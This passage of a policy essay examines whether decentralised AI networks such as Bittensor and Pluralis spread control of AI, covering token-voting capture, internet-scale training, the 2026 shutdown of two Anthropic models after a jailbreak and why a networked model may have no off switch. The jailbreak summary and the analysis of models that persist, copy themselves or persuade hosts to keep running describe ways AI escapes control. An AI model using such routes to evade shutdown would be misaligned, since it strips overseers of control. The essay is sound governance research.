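Researchers found similar patterns in DAOs unrelated to AI. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2023) studied 21 of them in *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* and found that voting rights were highly concentrated. In *Understanding Blockchain Governance*, Messias, Pahari and colleagues (2023) examined Compound, a lending service, and Uniswap, a token exchange. Ten voters held about 58% of the voting power at Compound and 45% at Uniswap. On average, fewer than three voters could supply half the votes a Compound proposal needed.

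Some DAOs deliberately let small groups make decisions. In the DAO behind the Ethereum Name Service, which gives blockchain accounts readable names, members vote on proposals to move money or change its software. These votes require a quorum of only 1% of the voting power, and at least half of the votes must be in favour. If nobody else took part, people with 1% of the voting power could pass a measure by themselves. A low quorum keeps an organisation working when most members are not interested, but it makes a surprise takeover easier.

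These organisations mostly manage financial software, so their members might take more interest in a vote on dangerous AI than in their usual votes, but there is little evidence either way. Allen and colleagues found in August 2026 that mainstream AI developers had not adopted decentralised governance to any real extent, and that many cryptocurrency projects were "decentralized in name only".

### Can better voting rules limit large holders?

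The simplest remedy is a cap on how much of each wallet's stake counts. Lui and Sun tested a cap at the 88th percentile of wallets by stake, so any stake above that level added no influence. In their data, the share of wallets needed for a majority rose from 1–2% to about 20%. But they didn't model how owners would respond to the cap. If it were 10,000 tokens, someone with a million could spread them over 100 wallets and lose no influence.

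Quadratic voting makes each extra vote more expensive. One vote costs one token, two cost four, and ten cost 100. Someone with 10,000 tokens could cast 100 votes, only ten times as many as someone with 100 tokens. But if the richer voter opened 100 accounts with 100 tokens in each, every account could cast ten votes, for a total of 1,000. Splitting tokens this way would favour large holders, whose influence quadratic voting is meant to limit, because small holders have much less to gain from it.

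Goertzel wants to give more weight to members with good reputations. This could help if reputation came from useful work that money cannot buy. Bittensor's trust score was a poor example because it came from validators whose influence depended on stake. The network has since stopped calculating it. Reputation also needs to be linked to a real person. Otherwise, someone could open 50 accounts that praise one another, or abandon an account with a bad record and start a new one.

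Reputation systems can create new weaknesses too. *Three fixes, three new attacks*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, considers a network that combines stake with a score for past contributions and needs a two-thirds majority to approve anything. The aim was for inactive validators to lose influence over time, but in a working model each fix made another attack possible. Reducing the weight of inactive validators could help an attacker who can force honest ones offline. Suppose the attacker has 40 of 100 votes and honest validators have the other 60. If the attacker forced enough of them offline for their combined weight to fall to 20 votes, the attacker would hold 40 of the remaining 60, which is exactly two-thirds.

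Delegation deals with low turnout by letting busy members give their votes to someone who has time to study the proposals, but it can also give a few delegates control of many votes. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li et al., 2026) lists the social network Steem among the systems with known takeover risks. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, and several cryptocurrency exchanges used tokens their customers had deposited to help him replace the elected validators. Many users then copied the network and continued without him.

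Members could delegate their votes to several representatives to keep any one person from gaining too much power, but they would need to know that the representatives were different people. Otherwise, one person could run five delegate accounts under different names and collect votes from members who thought they were spreading power.

All four remedies would therefore work better if the network could check that each voter was a separate person, perhaps with identity documents or a scan of the face or eye. That would be a big change for Bittensor, where miners can take part "globally and anonymously", according to its founding paper. The checks would also create a new chokepoint, because whoever ran them could refuse to admit critics. They would not stop a rich investor from paying real people to vote as instructed. If companies could vote too, one investment firm could cast many votes through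 its subsidiaries.

### Compared with a board of directors

A board avoids the problem of false identities because its members are few and publicly known, and each normally has one vote. Its decisions still depend on a small group:

| Group | Members | Smallest majority | Effective number of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of four | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Board of ten | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| The ten token holders above | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
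| Bittensor's triumvirate | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Bittensor's planned reviewers | up to 32 | 17 | up to 32 |

The ten token holders are easier to capture than a board of ten, because three of them acting together could control the vote. Their voting power is slightly less concentrated than that of OpenAI's six-member board in November 2023, measured by the effective number of voters, but dismissing Altman took four directors. These figures slightly overstate how hard boards are to capture, because they assume that every director attends, which Delaware law does not require. Equal votes also give little protection at a company like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg can replace the directors.

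Bittensor spreads some kinds of control more widely than a company does. Anyone can offer work, and each subnet has its own group of validators who decide who gets paid. In many subnets, that group probably includes more independent people than a typical board. A supplier who fell out with one subnet's validators could also look for work in another subnet, an option employees don't have within a company because it has only one board.

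Final authority over Bittensor's software lies with three keyholders, which is fewer people than sit on the board of OpenAI or Anthropic. Token holders cannot vote them out, whereas shareholders can usually vote out directors. Under the planned system, a proposal to replace a keyholder would first have to pass the triumvirate, so any two of the three could protect their own seats.

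## Whether decentralised networks have enough compute to matter

A network can only decentralise control of the compute it has. Even if Bittensor gave every participant an equal vote, those votes would not limit the models that a company trains in its own data centre. To affect the most powerful AI, networks would have to train frontier models themselves or attract much of the hardware that companies now use.

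### Why training over the internet is hard

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Chips process a batch of text, calculate small corrections to the parameters, exchange the corrections and start on the next batch. In an ordinary data centre they repeat this cycle several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. Home internet connections are about a thousand times slower than the cables that link those chips.

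Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over typical home internet connections. Sharing one round of corrections would take about eight days. The model's training took about 235,000 rounds, so repeating it this way would take some 5,000 years.

The solution is to communicate less. Each machine trains its own copy of the model for many rounds before combining its changes with everyone else's. Epoch AI reports that machines can work alone for up to 500 rounds with only a small loss of quality, which would cut the 5,000 years of communication to ten. Machines can also compress their messages by sending only the largest changes and rounding them. If that made the messages 100 times smaller, the ten years would fall to about five weeks.

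While the machines train separately, their copies of the model diverge, which reduces performance more as the number of machines grows. Using eight machines instead of one reduces performance as much as cutting the compute by a third. By a rough extrapolation, 10,000 machines would need six times as much compute as a data centre to train an equally good model.

Pluralis Research, Alexander Long's company, splits a model across machines instead of copying the whole model to each one. Each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the machines that hold the next layers. Someone with a single gaming graphics card can therefore help train a model too large to fit on it.

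Owners may also switch their machines off without warning. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during one 40-day Pluralis run. The software routed work around the missing machines, and training continued.

Dishonest participants are harder to deal with, because they might send invented corrections to collect a reward or harmful ones to spoil the model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a validator that checked samples of the work by testing whether the model predicted text better with a participant's corrections than without them. Each participant had its own share of the training text, and if its corrections improved predictions more on other text than on that share, it had probably copied someone else's work.

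### The largest runs so far

The table compares four models trained from scratch over the internet. It gives compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations with decimal numbers, and training text in tokens, which are word fragments unrelated to blockchain tokens.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Word fragments | Who supplied the compute | Total compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
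| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants, up to 14 machines at once | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | about 3 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Open to strangers, up to 20 at once and at least 70 in all | about 5 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | Pluralis and strangers, who supplied about 60 machines at once and 330 in all | 3 × 10²² |

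The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from a rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each word fragment. For Covenant-72B, that gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

Prime Intellect's main decentralised project of 2025, INTELLECT-2, used more than 800 machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Kryś and colleagues note that the resulting model seemed to perform worse than the one it started from, though the decentralised method may not have been the cause. For its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect went back to centralised training.

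Covenant-72B is the best evidence that open participation can work at a larger scale. Its machines spent almost 95% of the time training, stopping for about 70 seconds after every 20 minutes to exchange results. On a standard test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained on nearly twice as much text. An early version of Consilience scored 24.2% on the same test, about what random guessing would get with four options per question.

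Anyone could join the Covenant run without permission, but Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which few individuals could afford. Participants also exchanged results through storage run by one company, Cloudflare, which could presumably have interrupted the training.

Pluralis-8B was open to owners of much cheaper hardware, but Pluralis kept more control. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized". Pluralis used its own server to control who could join and which part of the model they would work on. Only Pluralis machines handled the first and last of the model's seven stages and averaged everyone's results. Those two stages had 30% of the run's processing power. If Pluralis used similar machines in the middle stages, it supplied more than half of the total.

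Long hopes that nobody could extract a shared model. Although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party in this run ever held all of the model, Pluralis could presumably have assembled it, because it had machines in every stage and regularly saved the parameters to cloud storage.

### How far behind the frontier

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,000 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and the compute used to train frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If that continued, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

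Decentralised training has been growing faster than frontier training, though from a tiny base. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. If that continued and frontier training kept growing about fivefold a year, the gap would shrink fourfold each year, and a 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years (4⁵ = 1,024). Epoch AI itself estimated five and a half years, and thought decentralised networks were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

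The 2026 runs don't suggest that networks will reach that point sooner. Neither Covenant-72B nor Pluralis-8B used more than 6 × 10²³ FLOP, Epoch AI's upper estimate for the largest decentralised runs of 2025. The whole Pluralis system had about as much raw processing power as 40 H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre has the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s.

Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, gives some idea of how much hardware a decentralised network could gather. At its peak in 2020, it could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is similar to the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but much less than today's frontier models use. Folding@home also benefited from the public's desire to help during a pandemic, and a network that trained commercial chatbots might attract less goodwill.

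### What Bitcoin's electricity shows

In *A Third Path* (2025), Long wrote that volunteers would never supply enough compute for a frontier model, so contributors need a way to profit. Protocol learning therefore offers them a share of the model. Pluralis raised $7.6 million from investors to develop the method.

Long compared Bitcoin with Meta to argue that payment can attract computing hardware to a decentralised network. Bitcoin mining used about 150 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, or roughly 17 gigawatts on average. Meta planned to have bought 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, which would draw about 0.24 gigawatts at full power. Bitcoin's rewards had therefore attracted machines that used about 70 times as much power as one of the largest corporate purchases of AI chips would.

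None of those machines could help train a model. Bitcoin mining chips can do little except guess numbers and check whether they pass a mathematical test. Training requires chips that can multiply huge tables of decimal numbers, with a lot of fast memory to hold them. Long compared electricity use because mining involves no floating-point operations (arithmetic on decimal numbers).

The comparison shows that people will spend heavily on hardware if software reliably pays them, even with no company in charge. But mining is unusually easy to organise this way. Miners can guess independently, so slow connections hardly matter, and anyone can check a winning guess instantly. Long acknowledges that there is no effective way to prove that someone has correctly done the calculations for a frontier model. A network's owners would also have to find customers for the model.

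Electricity is a misleading measure too, because AI hardware costs far more per watt than mining equipment. Epoch AI valued Bitcoin's mining equipment at about $30 billion, which would pay for an AI data centre of roughly one gigawatt. Measured by cost, Bitcoin's rewards had attracted about four times as much hardware as Meta's purchase, not 70 times. That would still be a serious amount for AI, since Epoch AI estimated that a one-gigawatt site could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the compute used to train Grok 4.

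Companies have added much more compute since Long made the comparison. Colossus 2 alone has more than four times the compute of Meta's 350,000 chips. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 very large sites, some still under construction, together have the equivalent of about 12 million H100s. According to Epoch AI, spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year. All of Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about eleven days of that spending.

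### The dilemma of scale

If decentralised networks stay small, their rules will not restrain frontier companies. Even if members of Covenant's network had voted unanimously never to train a model that helps people make weapons, OpenAI would still have been free to train one.

Frontier training currently needs sites that outsiders can find, which gives governments one of their few means of controlling AI. Decentralised networks could weaken that control if they grow large. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI hardware and had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Governments that agreed to pause frontier training could use similar methods to check that others were complying, but they could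 not check thousands of machines in homes and offices this way.

Kryś and colleagues warn that training methods that need less communication could make large runs harder to detect and weaken laws that apply to models above a certain amount of compute. But they still expect the developers with the most chips to stay ahead, which would keep export controls useful. They also suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and society develops good enough defences.

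A decentralised network might become dangerous long before it could restrain companies. It would have to keep up with an advancing frontier to compete with them, but the compute needed to train a model capable of causing a catastrophe keeps falling as methods improve. Suppose such a model needed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement fell threefold each year. After five years it would need about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only four times as much as Covenant-72B. Networks could reach that level while companies were still far ahead.

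The dilemma is weaker for a network of large, registered data centres. If 20 countries each contributed one, they could share control of a frontier model while inspectors monitored every site. But such a network would have to turn away anonymous owners, giving up the open entry that Covenant and Pluralis have worked to make possible.

### Could networks draw compute away from companies?

Advocates reply that networks could attract existing hardware rather than build everything themselves. In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, Jake Brukhman (2026) argues that people who see a contest between the United States and China are overlooking a third competitor. Brukhman heads CoinFund, one of the two lead investors in Pluralis.

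Decentralised networks have plenty of hardware to compete for. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, and by Liang's figures the 60 largest sites hold only about 27% of the world's total. Some of the rest must be idle for part of the day.

A network would have to pay the hardware's owners well. Pluralis-8B got 63% as much training from each unit of processing power as a comparable data centre would have. If a company could afford to pay $2 an hour for a chip, a network selling the same training at the same price could afford only about $1.26, so most owners would choose the company. A network would have a better chance with idle chips, because their owners would otherwise earn nothing, or with people who accept less money in return for a share of the model.

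Companies also want to use idle chips. Google DeepMind (2026) has developed a method for training one model across distant sites at ordinary internet speeds, and presents it as a way to use spare capacity wherever it exists. Any method that helps strangers pool their machines can also help Google use more of its own.

Growth in the supply of chips could help either the leading companies or the networks. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the compute used in frontier training. Because the companies can't outgrow the supply forever, they will have to take a larger share of the world's chips, which would leave less for networks, or slow down, which would make them easier to catch. Competition from networks for chips would restrain the companies only if it forced them to slow down. If higher demand led manufacturers to make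 more chips, two groups would be training powerful models instead of one.

### Would the chokepoint disappear anyway?

Advocates can also argue that training would not stay concentrated in one place even without decentralised networks. Companies are already spreading their training out, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity at a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a developer could divide a ten-gigawatt training run among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

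Spreading compute across a dozen large sites would make inspection harder, but the sites would still be easy to see from space, and one company could order them all to stop. Epoch AI also expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres before they resort to spreading compute this way. A pause depends most on whether inspectors can find the sites and the people responsible for them, and a company with a dozen sites is much easier to find than a network of anonymous owners.

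The argument is stronger when it rests on training efficiency. If dangerous models keep needing less compute to train, a small company or a criminal group with a few racks of chips will eventually be able to make one without a decentralised network, and controls on large data centres would not stop them.

Even so, large networks could matter by bringing forward the date when inspectors can no longer reliably detect dangerous training. If that date came in six years instead of ten, the world would have four fewer years in which it could pause AI development and check that everyone had stopped. Governments could still limit the supply of new chips at the few factories that make them, but they would find it much harder to account for the chips already spread around the world in these networks.

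## How fast a dangerous system can be stopped

Finding a dangerous model helps only if somebody can then stop it. The argument for networks assumes, as part of its fifth premise, that they can respond to danger in time. For companies, the best evidence on speed comes from June 2026, when Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models in one evening.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable went on general sale with safeguards meant to block this kind of work. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending their own systems.

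Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday during a call about something else, and then told the Treasury secretary. On Friday 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

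A formal order from the Commerce Department followed at 5:21 pm Eastern. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including US residents and Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

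Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension at 8:50 pm, about three and a half hours after the order, according to *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), from the monitoring service IsDown. Burns wrote in *US export control directive forces Anthropic to disable Fable 5* that he still had access to Fable at about 9:20 pm and lost it at about 10:05 pm. The shutdown therefore took between three and a half and four and three-quarter hours.

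The order did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had told the company about a jailbreak, which it said amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and that other public models could do the same work. Applying the same standard to everyone, it wrote, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent legal process.

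The government let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

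### Was it right to stop them?

The shutdown was fast partly because Anthropic and its cloud partners ran the models, the company obeyed the order, and the models did not resist. If a thief had already copied the parameters, the order would not have stopped that copy from running.

Raising the alarm also took much longer than acting on it. Three days passed between the release and the order, during which anyone else who found the jailbreak could have used it. The government acted when it did because Jassy happened to have a call with the White House. The ability to shut a system down within four hours is much less useful if nobody notices the danger for weeks.

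It is harder to say whether the models were dangerous enough to justify the order. In Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models found the same software flaws that Fable had found for Amazon. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If these results are right, the shutdown prevented very little harm, since an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

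But Anthropic was defending its own product while preparing to sell shares to the public. It had also said publicly that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought the company had invited the order by describing its product as a munition.

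Others suspected a political motive. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground".

Published accounts describe calls between executives and officials, and none mentions a vote by Anthropic's board. One company controlled the models, so the government could stop them with a single letter. The letter would have worked just as quickly if the government's reasons had been bad, so the order is evidence of state power as well as of how quickly a system can be stopped.

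### Why a network may have no off switch

A few people can order a company to unplug its servers. In the kind of network that Long proposes, a model keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold all of it. The no-off problem is that stopping the model might require nearly all participants to withdraw at about the same time, even though each earns money by staying.

A calculation can estimate how many machines would have to leave a network to stop a model. Suppose the network splits the model into 100 parts and keeps ten copies of each, so that each of 1,000 machines holds one copy of one part. The model runs as long as at least one copy of every part remains. If each machine leaves independently with probability q, all ten copies of a given part disappear with probability q¹⁰. The part survives with probability 1 − q¹⁰, and the whole model survives with probability (1 − q¹⁰)¹⁰⁰.

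| Chance that each machine leaves | Chance that the model still runs, with 10 copies of each part | Chance that it still runs, with 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 55% | 99.6% |
| 70% | 6% | 92% |
| 80% | 0.001% | 31% |

With ten copies, the model would probably survive losing half its machines but not 70% of them. It would probably survive a 70% loss with twenty copies.

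The calculation assumes that nobody joins or makes new copies once the withdrawals begin, but in a real network people might do both. Kryś and colleagues note that a network without a central coordinator can reorganise itself when a machine fails and bring in replacements, which would make the model harder to stop than the table suggests.

It also assumes that owners decide independently, which could make the model look harder to stop than it is. If one cloud company hosted all ten copies of a single part, it could stop the model by switching off ten machines, or 1% of the total. Today's networks have similar weak points. Only Pluralis's own machines handled the first and last stages of Pluralis-8B, so the company could have ended that run at any time. The no-off problem is mainly a forecast of what will happen if developers remove such dependence.

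### Paid to stay

Dividing a fixed daily payment among the machines in a network makes a mass withdrawal less likely. Suppose the network pays out 1,000 tokens a day, split equally among 1,000 machines, so each earns one token. If owners withdraw 700 machines because the model seems dangerous, each of the other 300 earns 3.3 tokens. The token's price would have to fall by more than 70% before staying became less profitable than it was before the withdrawal.

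An owner who wants the model stopped also achieves very little alone. If every other machine has a 60% chance of leaving, an owner who leaves gives up her income and reduces the chance that the model keeps running only from 54.9% to 54.3%.

Long adds that newcomers would have to turn down the same income. A model that was good at influencing people might persuade some of them to join. It would not need to be conscious or have goals of its own to do this, and might simply be very useful to its customers.

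Long suggests that, in an emergency, outsiders could ruin a model still in training by repeatedly joining the network and sending false calculations, losing their deposits each time. This would work only if the network checked only a sample of the work. If it could easily check everything, it would keep saboteurs out, and Long thinks the only remaining option might be to disrupt the physical communications between machines. Sabotage would also have no effect on a finished model, which no longer learns from participants' calculations.

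Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues' later paper, *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), describes software that can transform the model's parts every 30 seconds, so that parts from different times do not fit together. It adds only about 3% to the model's response time. An owner could not gather the parts over time and keep a private copy running after a shutdown. If every current copy of one part were lost, old copies might not work as replacements, which would make the shutdown harder to reverse. But the police could not seize machines one at a time and assemble the model to test what it could do.

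A downloadable open model is also hard to stop, because nobody can recall every copy. Kryś and colleagues argue that this is less serious than it sounds, since running such a model at scale takes specialised hardware that most people cannot afford and that usually sits in large data centres. Authorities can go to those data centres to stop the model, but they might have no obvious place to go if a network ran powerful models entirely on its members' machines.

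### How crypto networks have met emergencies

Crypto networks have had many emergencies, most of them thefts. One of the first large ones began on 17 June 2016, when an attacker used a flaw in the code of The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, to start draining its money. Nobody had the authority to reverse the transfers, but the fund's code prevented the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks.

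Ethereum's developers used that time to write new software that would return the money to investors. Most of the network switched to it on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. The rest kept the old version running under the name Ethereum Classic. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) use the episode to illustrate that even a supposedly unchangeable record depends on people's decisions when the stakes are high.

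The fork worked because the money was stuck and the loss was reversible. A fork would be a poor way to stop a dangerous AI model, because if 90% of a network's members adopted a version without the model and 10% kept the old one, the model might still be running.

Bittensor reacted much faster to a theft in 2024. According to the Opentensor Foundation's account in The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024), an attacker began emptying wallets at 7:06 pm UTC on 2 July. The foundation noticed unusual transfers at 7:26 and halted all transactions 15 minutes later by putting the network's validators behind a firewall. The network was still not processing transactions about a day and a half later.

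Sources disagree on these times. Rekt's *Bittensor* says the thefts lasted about three hours and may be linked to the theft of tokens worth $11.2 million on 1 June, a month earlier. The attacker got in through a fake copy of Bittensor's software that people downloaded between 22 and 29 May, so the danger went unnoticed for about five weeks.

The foundation could act this quickly because it was in control. CryptoSlate quoted one crypto enthusiast who thought the halt might damage Bittensor's reputation for being decentralised. The halt also stopped only transactions. Miners run AI models on their own machines, and freezing the record of who owns which tokens does not switch those machines off.

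Some networks give emergency powers to an elected or appointed council. In April 2026 an attacker stole $292 million from Kelp DAO, a crypto investment service, and kept some of it on Arbitrum, a network that handles transactions for Ethereum. According to Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO*, nine of the twelve members of Arbitrum's Security Council voted to freeze the money held there, and the council froze it at 11:26 pm Eastern time on Monday 20 April.

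The theft had happened over the weekend, so the council took somewhere between one and three days. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) put the frozen sum at about $71 million, roughly a quarter of what the attacker took. The council changed one of the network's programs, moved the money and changed the program back in a single step. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that releasing the money requires a further decision by the network's ordinary governance. The twelve council members therefore could not decide alone who should get it.

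### Small groups act faster than votes

These cases fit a wider pattern. Elem and Talmon collected 705 attacks on crypto projects between 2016 and 2026 and checked the details of 52 emergency responses. They compared responses by people who held special cryptographic keys, by councils with delegated powers, and by a vote or a broad community decision:

| Who responded | Cases | Usual time to contain the attack | Average success at containing it |
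|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | 38 | about 30 minutes | 38% |
| Councils | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54% |
| Votes or community decisions | 5 | days to weeks | 88% |

Five votes are too few to show that voting works best, and in two of them somebody else had already frozen the money before the decision. In May 2025, for example, an attacker stole $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators quickly froze $162 million of it by refusing to process the attacker's transactions. A later vote, with 90.9% of the stake in favour, approved returning the frozen money to its owners. If the validators had waited for the vote, there might have been nothing left to return.

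Votes are slow partly because the rules allow days for each stage. A change under Bittensor's planned system could take nine days, seven for the triumvirate and two for the reviewers. Gnosis Chain, another blockchain, needed about 30 days to approve and carry out a fork that recovered $9.4 million after a theft in November 2025.

These delays would be much more dangerous with an AI system that was copying itself. If the number of copies doubled every day, one copy would become 512 in nine days. After 30 days there would be about a billion, if there were enough machines to hold them.

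Bittensor's foundation halted transactions faster than Anthropic withdrew its models, so a network with a token is not necessarily slower than a company. But every fast response here came from a small group with special powers. Advocates who cite such responses as evidence that networks can handle emergencies are relying on the least decentralised part of the network.

### Are slow decisions safer?

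A slow process can prevent a rash decision. If the June order was a mistake, a rule requiring officials to publish their evidence and wait a week might have spared Anthropic's customers a 19-day interruption. OpenAI's directors might also have done better in 2023 if something had forced them to slow down.

Rash shutdowns can themselves be dangerous. The organisations that used Mythos were looking for flaws in important software to repair before criminals found them. They lost access to the model for at least two weeks. No public evidence shows that an attack succeeded as a result, but another shutdown might disable an AI system that protects a hospital or a power grid.

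Still, people can usually reverse a mistaken shutdown, but not a pandemic. Suppose a needless shutdown does one unit of harm and failing to stop a real emergency does 1,000. Shutting a model down is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 1 in 1,001. An authority that always acted at that threshold would be wrong about 1,000 times for every time it was right, and companies could hardly release anything. Anthropic feared a result close to this if the government applied its standard to everyone.

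It would be better to stop a system quickly but temporarily, and let the slower process decide what happens next. Arbitrum's rules work roughly like this. The American government had no comparable procedure in June, and Anthropic had to negotiate an end to the intervention. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that if governments are going to intervene in releases, companies need a predictable process and need to know the standards in advance.

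Advocates can also say that a network survives the loss of any one operator, which is an advantage for customers. In June a single company's decision cut off every user of Fable, while a network with ten copies of each part would keep running with little disruption if one operator withdrew. A government would also find it harder to shut down a network for political reasons. But spare copies that protect a useful model from a power cut would also keep a dangerous model running after a government ordered it shut down. Whether they make the world safer depends on whether losing a useful model is more likely than failing to stop a dangerous one, and on how much harm each would do.

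### Emergency powers with limits

A network could give a small group the power to stop a model and limit that power to prevent abuse. Elem and Talmon suggest weighing this trade-off by adding up the expected harms of an emergency power. These include the burden of having to trust whoever holds it, which people bear even if nothing goes wrong. For each kind of emergency, the expected harm is its probability multiplied by the sum of the damage done before anyone stops it and the disruption the stop causes.

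Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an attack that does $1 million of damage an hour. A council that took one hour to stop it would allow an expected $100,000 of damage a year. A vote that took nine days, or 216 hours, would allow $21.6 million. If both caused the same disruption, the council would be the better choice unless the expected cost of it abusing its power exceeded $21.5 million a year. Elem and Talmon warn that nobody can measure this cost of trust with much confidence. Their formula also assumes that damage builds up at a steady rate, so it understates the cost of delay when a system is spreading.

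One way to limit a power is to let it expire. Balancer, a crypto exchange, let its team pause each trading pool only for a fixed period after the pool was created. When an attacker exploited a flaw in November 2025, the team could pause the newer pools, but its power over some older ones had expired, so the attack on those pools succeeded. The time limit protected users from the team, but it also left them exposed to a flaw that was still undiscovered when the power expired.

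Elem and Talmon therefore recommend that such powers end only after a project has passed specific security tests, and that councils have to seek renewal regularly. But renewal can become automatic, and they note that Israel has repeatedly renewed a state of emergency it first declared in 1948. After the same attack, a group of seven keyholders at StakeWise, a crypto investment service, used their special powers to recover $20.7 million. The project then began a vote to give those powers up instead. Doing so would make abuse less likely, but the keyholders could not use the powers in the next attack.

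Another way is to make the power narrow. In Elem and Talmon's cases, actions against a single account or feature contained attacks in a median of 90 minutes, compared with 114 for actions against a whole project or network, and were no less successful on average. But an attacker can get around a narrow measure. After the Balancer attack, the blockchain company Sonic Labs froze suspected accounts within two hours, yet 78.5% of the money escaped because the attacker had authorised a different account to move it.

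Jailbreaks pose a similar problem, because blocking one wording may leave another that works. In June, Anthropic took a few hours to withdraw Fable completely and more than two weeks to bring it back with a classifier aimed at the Amazon technique. A council that could only block particular uses of a model might have no working block ready in the first hours of an emergency.

Any such council also could not guarantee a shutdown if the model ran on its members' own machines. It could stop the network's payments, which would remove the main reason to keep the machines running, but it could not prevent somebody else from paying the owners to continue. It could also require every machine to run software that shuts the model down on the council's command, or that needs fresh permission from several named parties before each job, but an owner with full control of a machine could remove that software.

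## Who answers for harm

Part of the fifth premise of the argument for networks is that people can hold someone to account for what a network does. Accountability has four parts: outsiders can identify who was responsible, make them explain what happened, punish them if they did wrong, and make them repair the damage or pay for it. One part can work without the others. For example, a court can jail a thief who has spent the money she stole, but her victims may get nothing back.

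Compensation cannot bring back people killed in a catastrophe, so accountability matters most for its effect beforehand. People who expect to face questions, punishment or bankruptcy have a reason to be careful.

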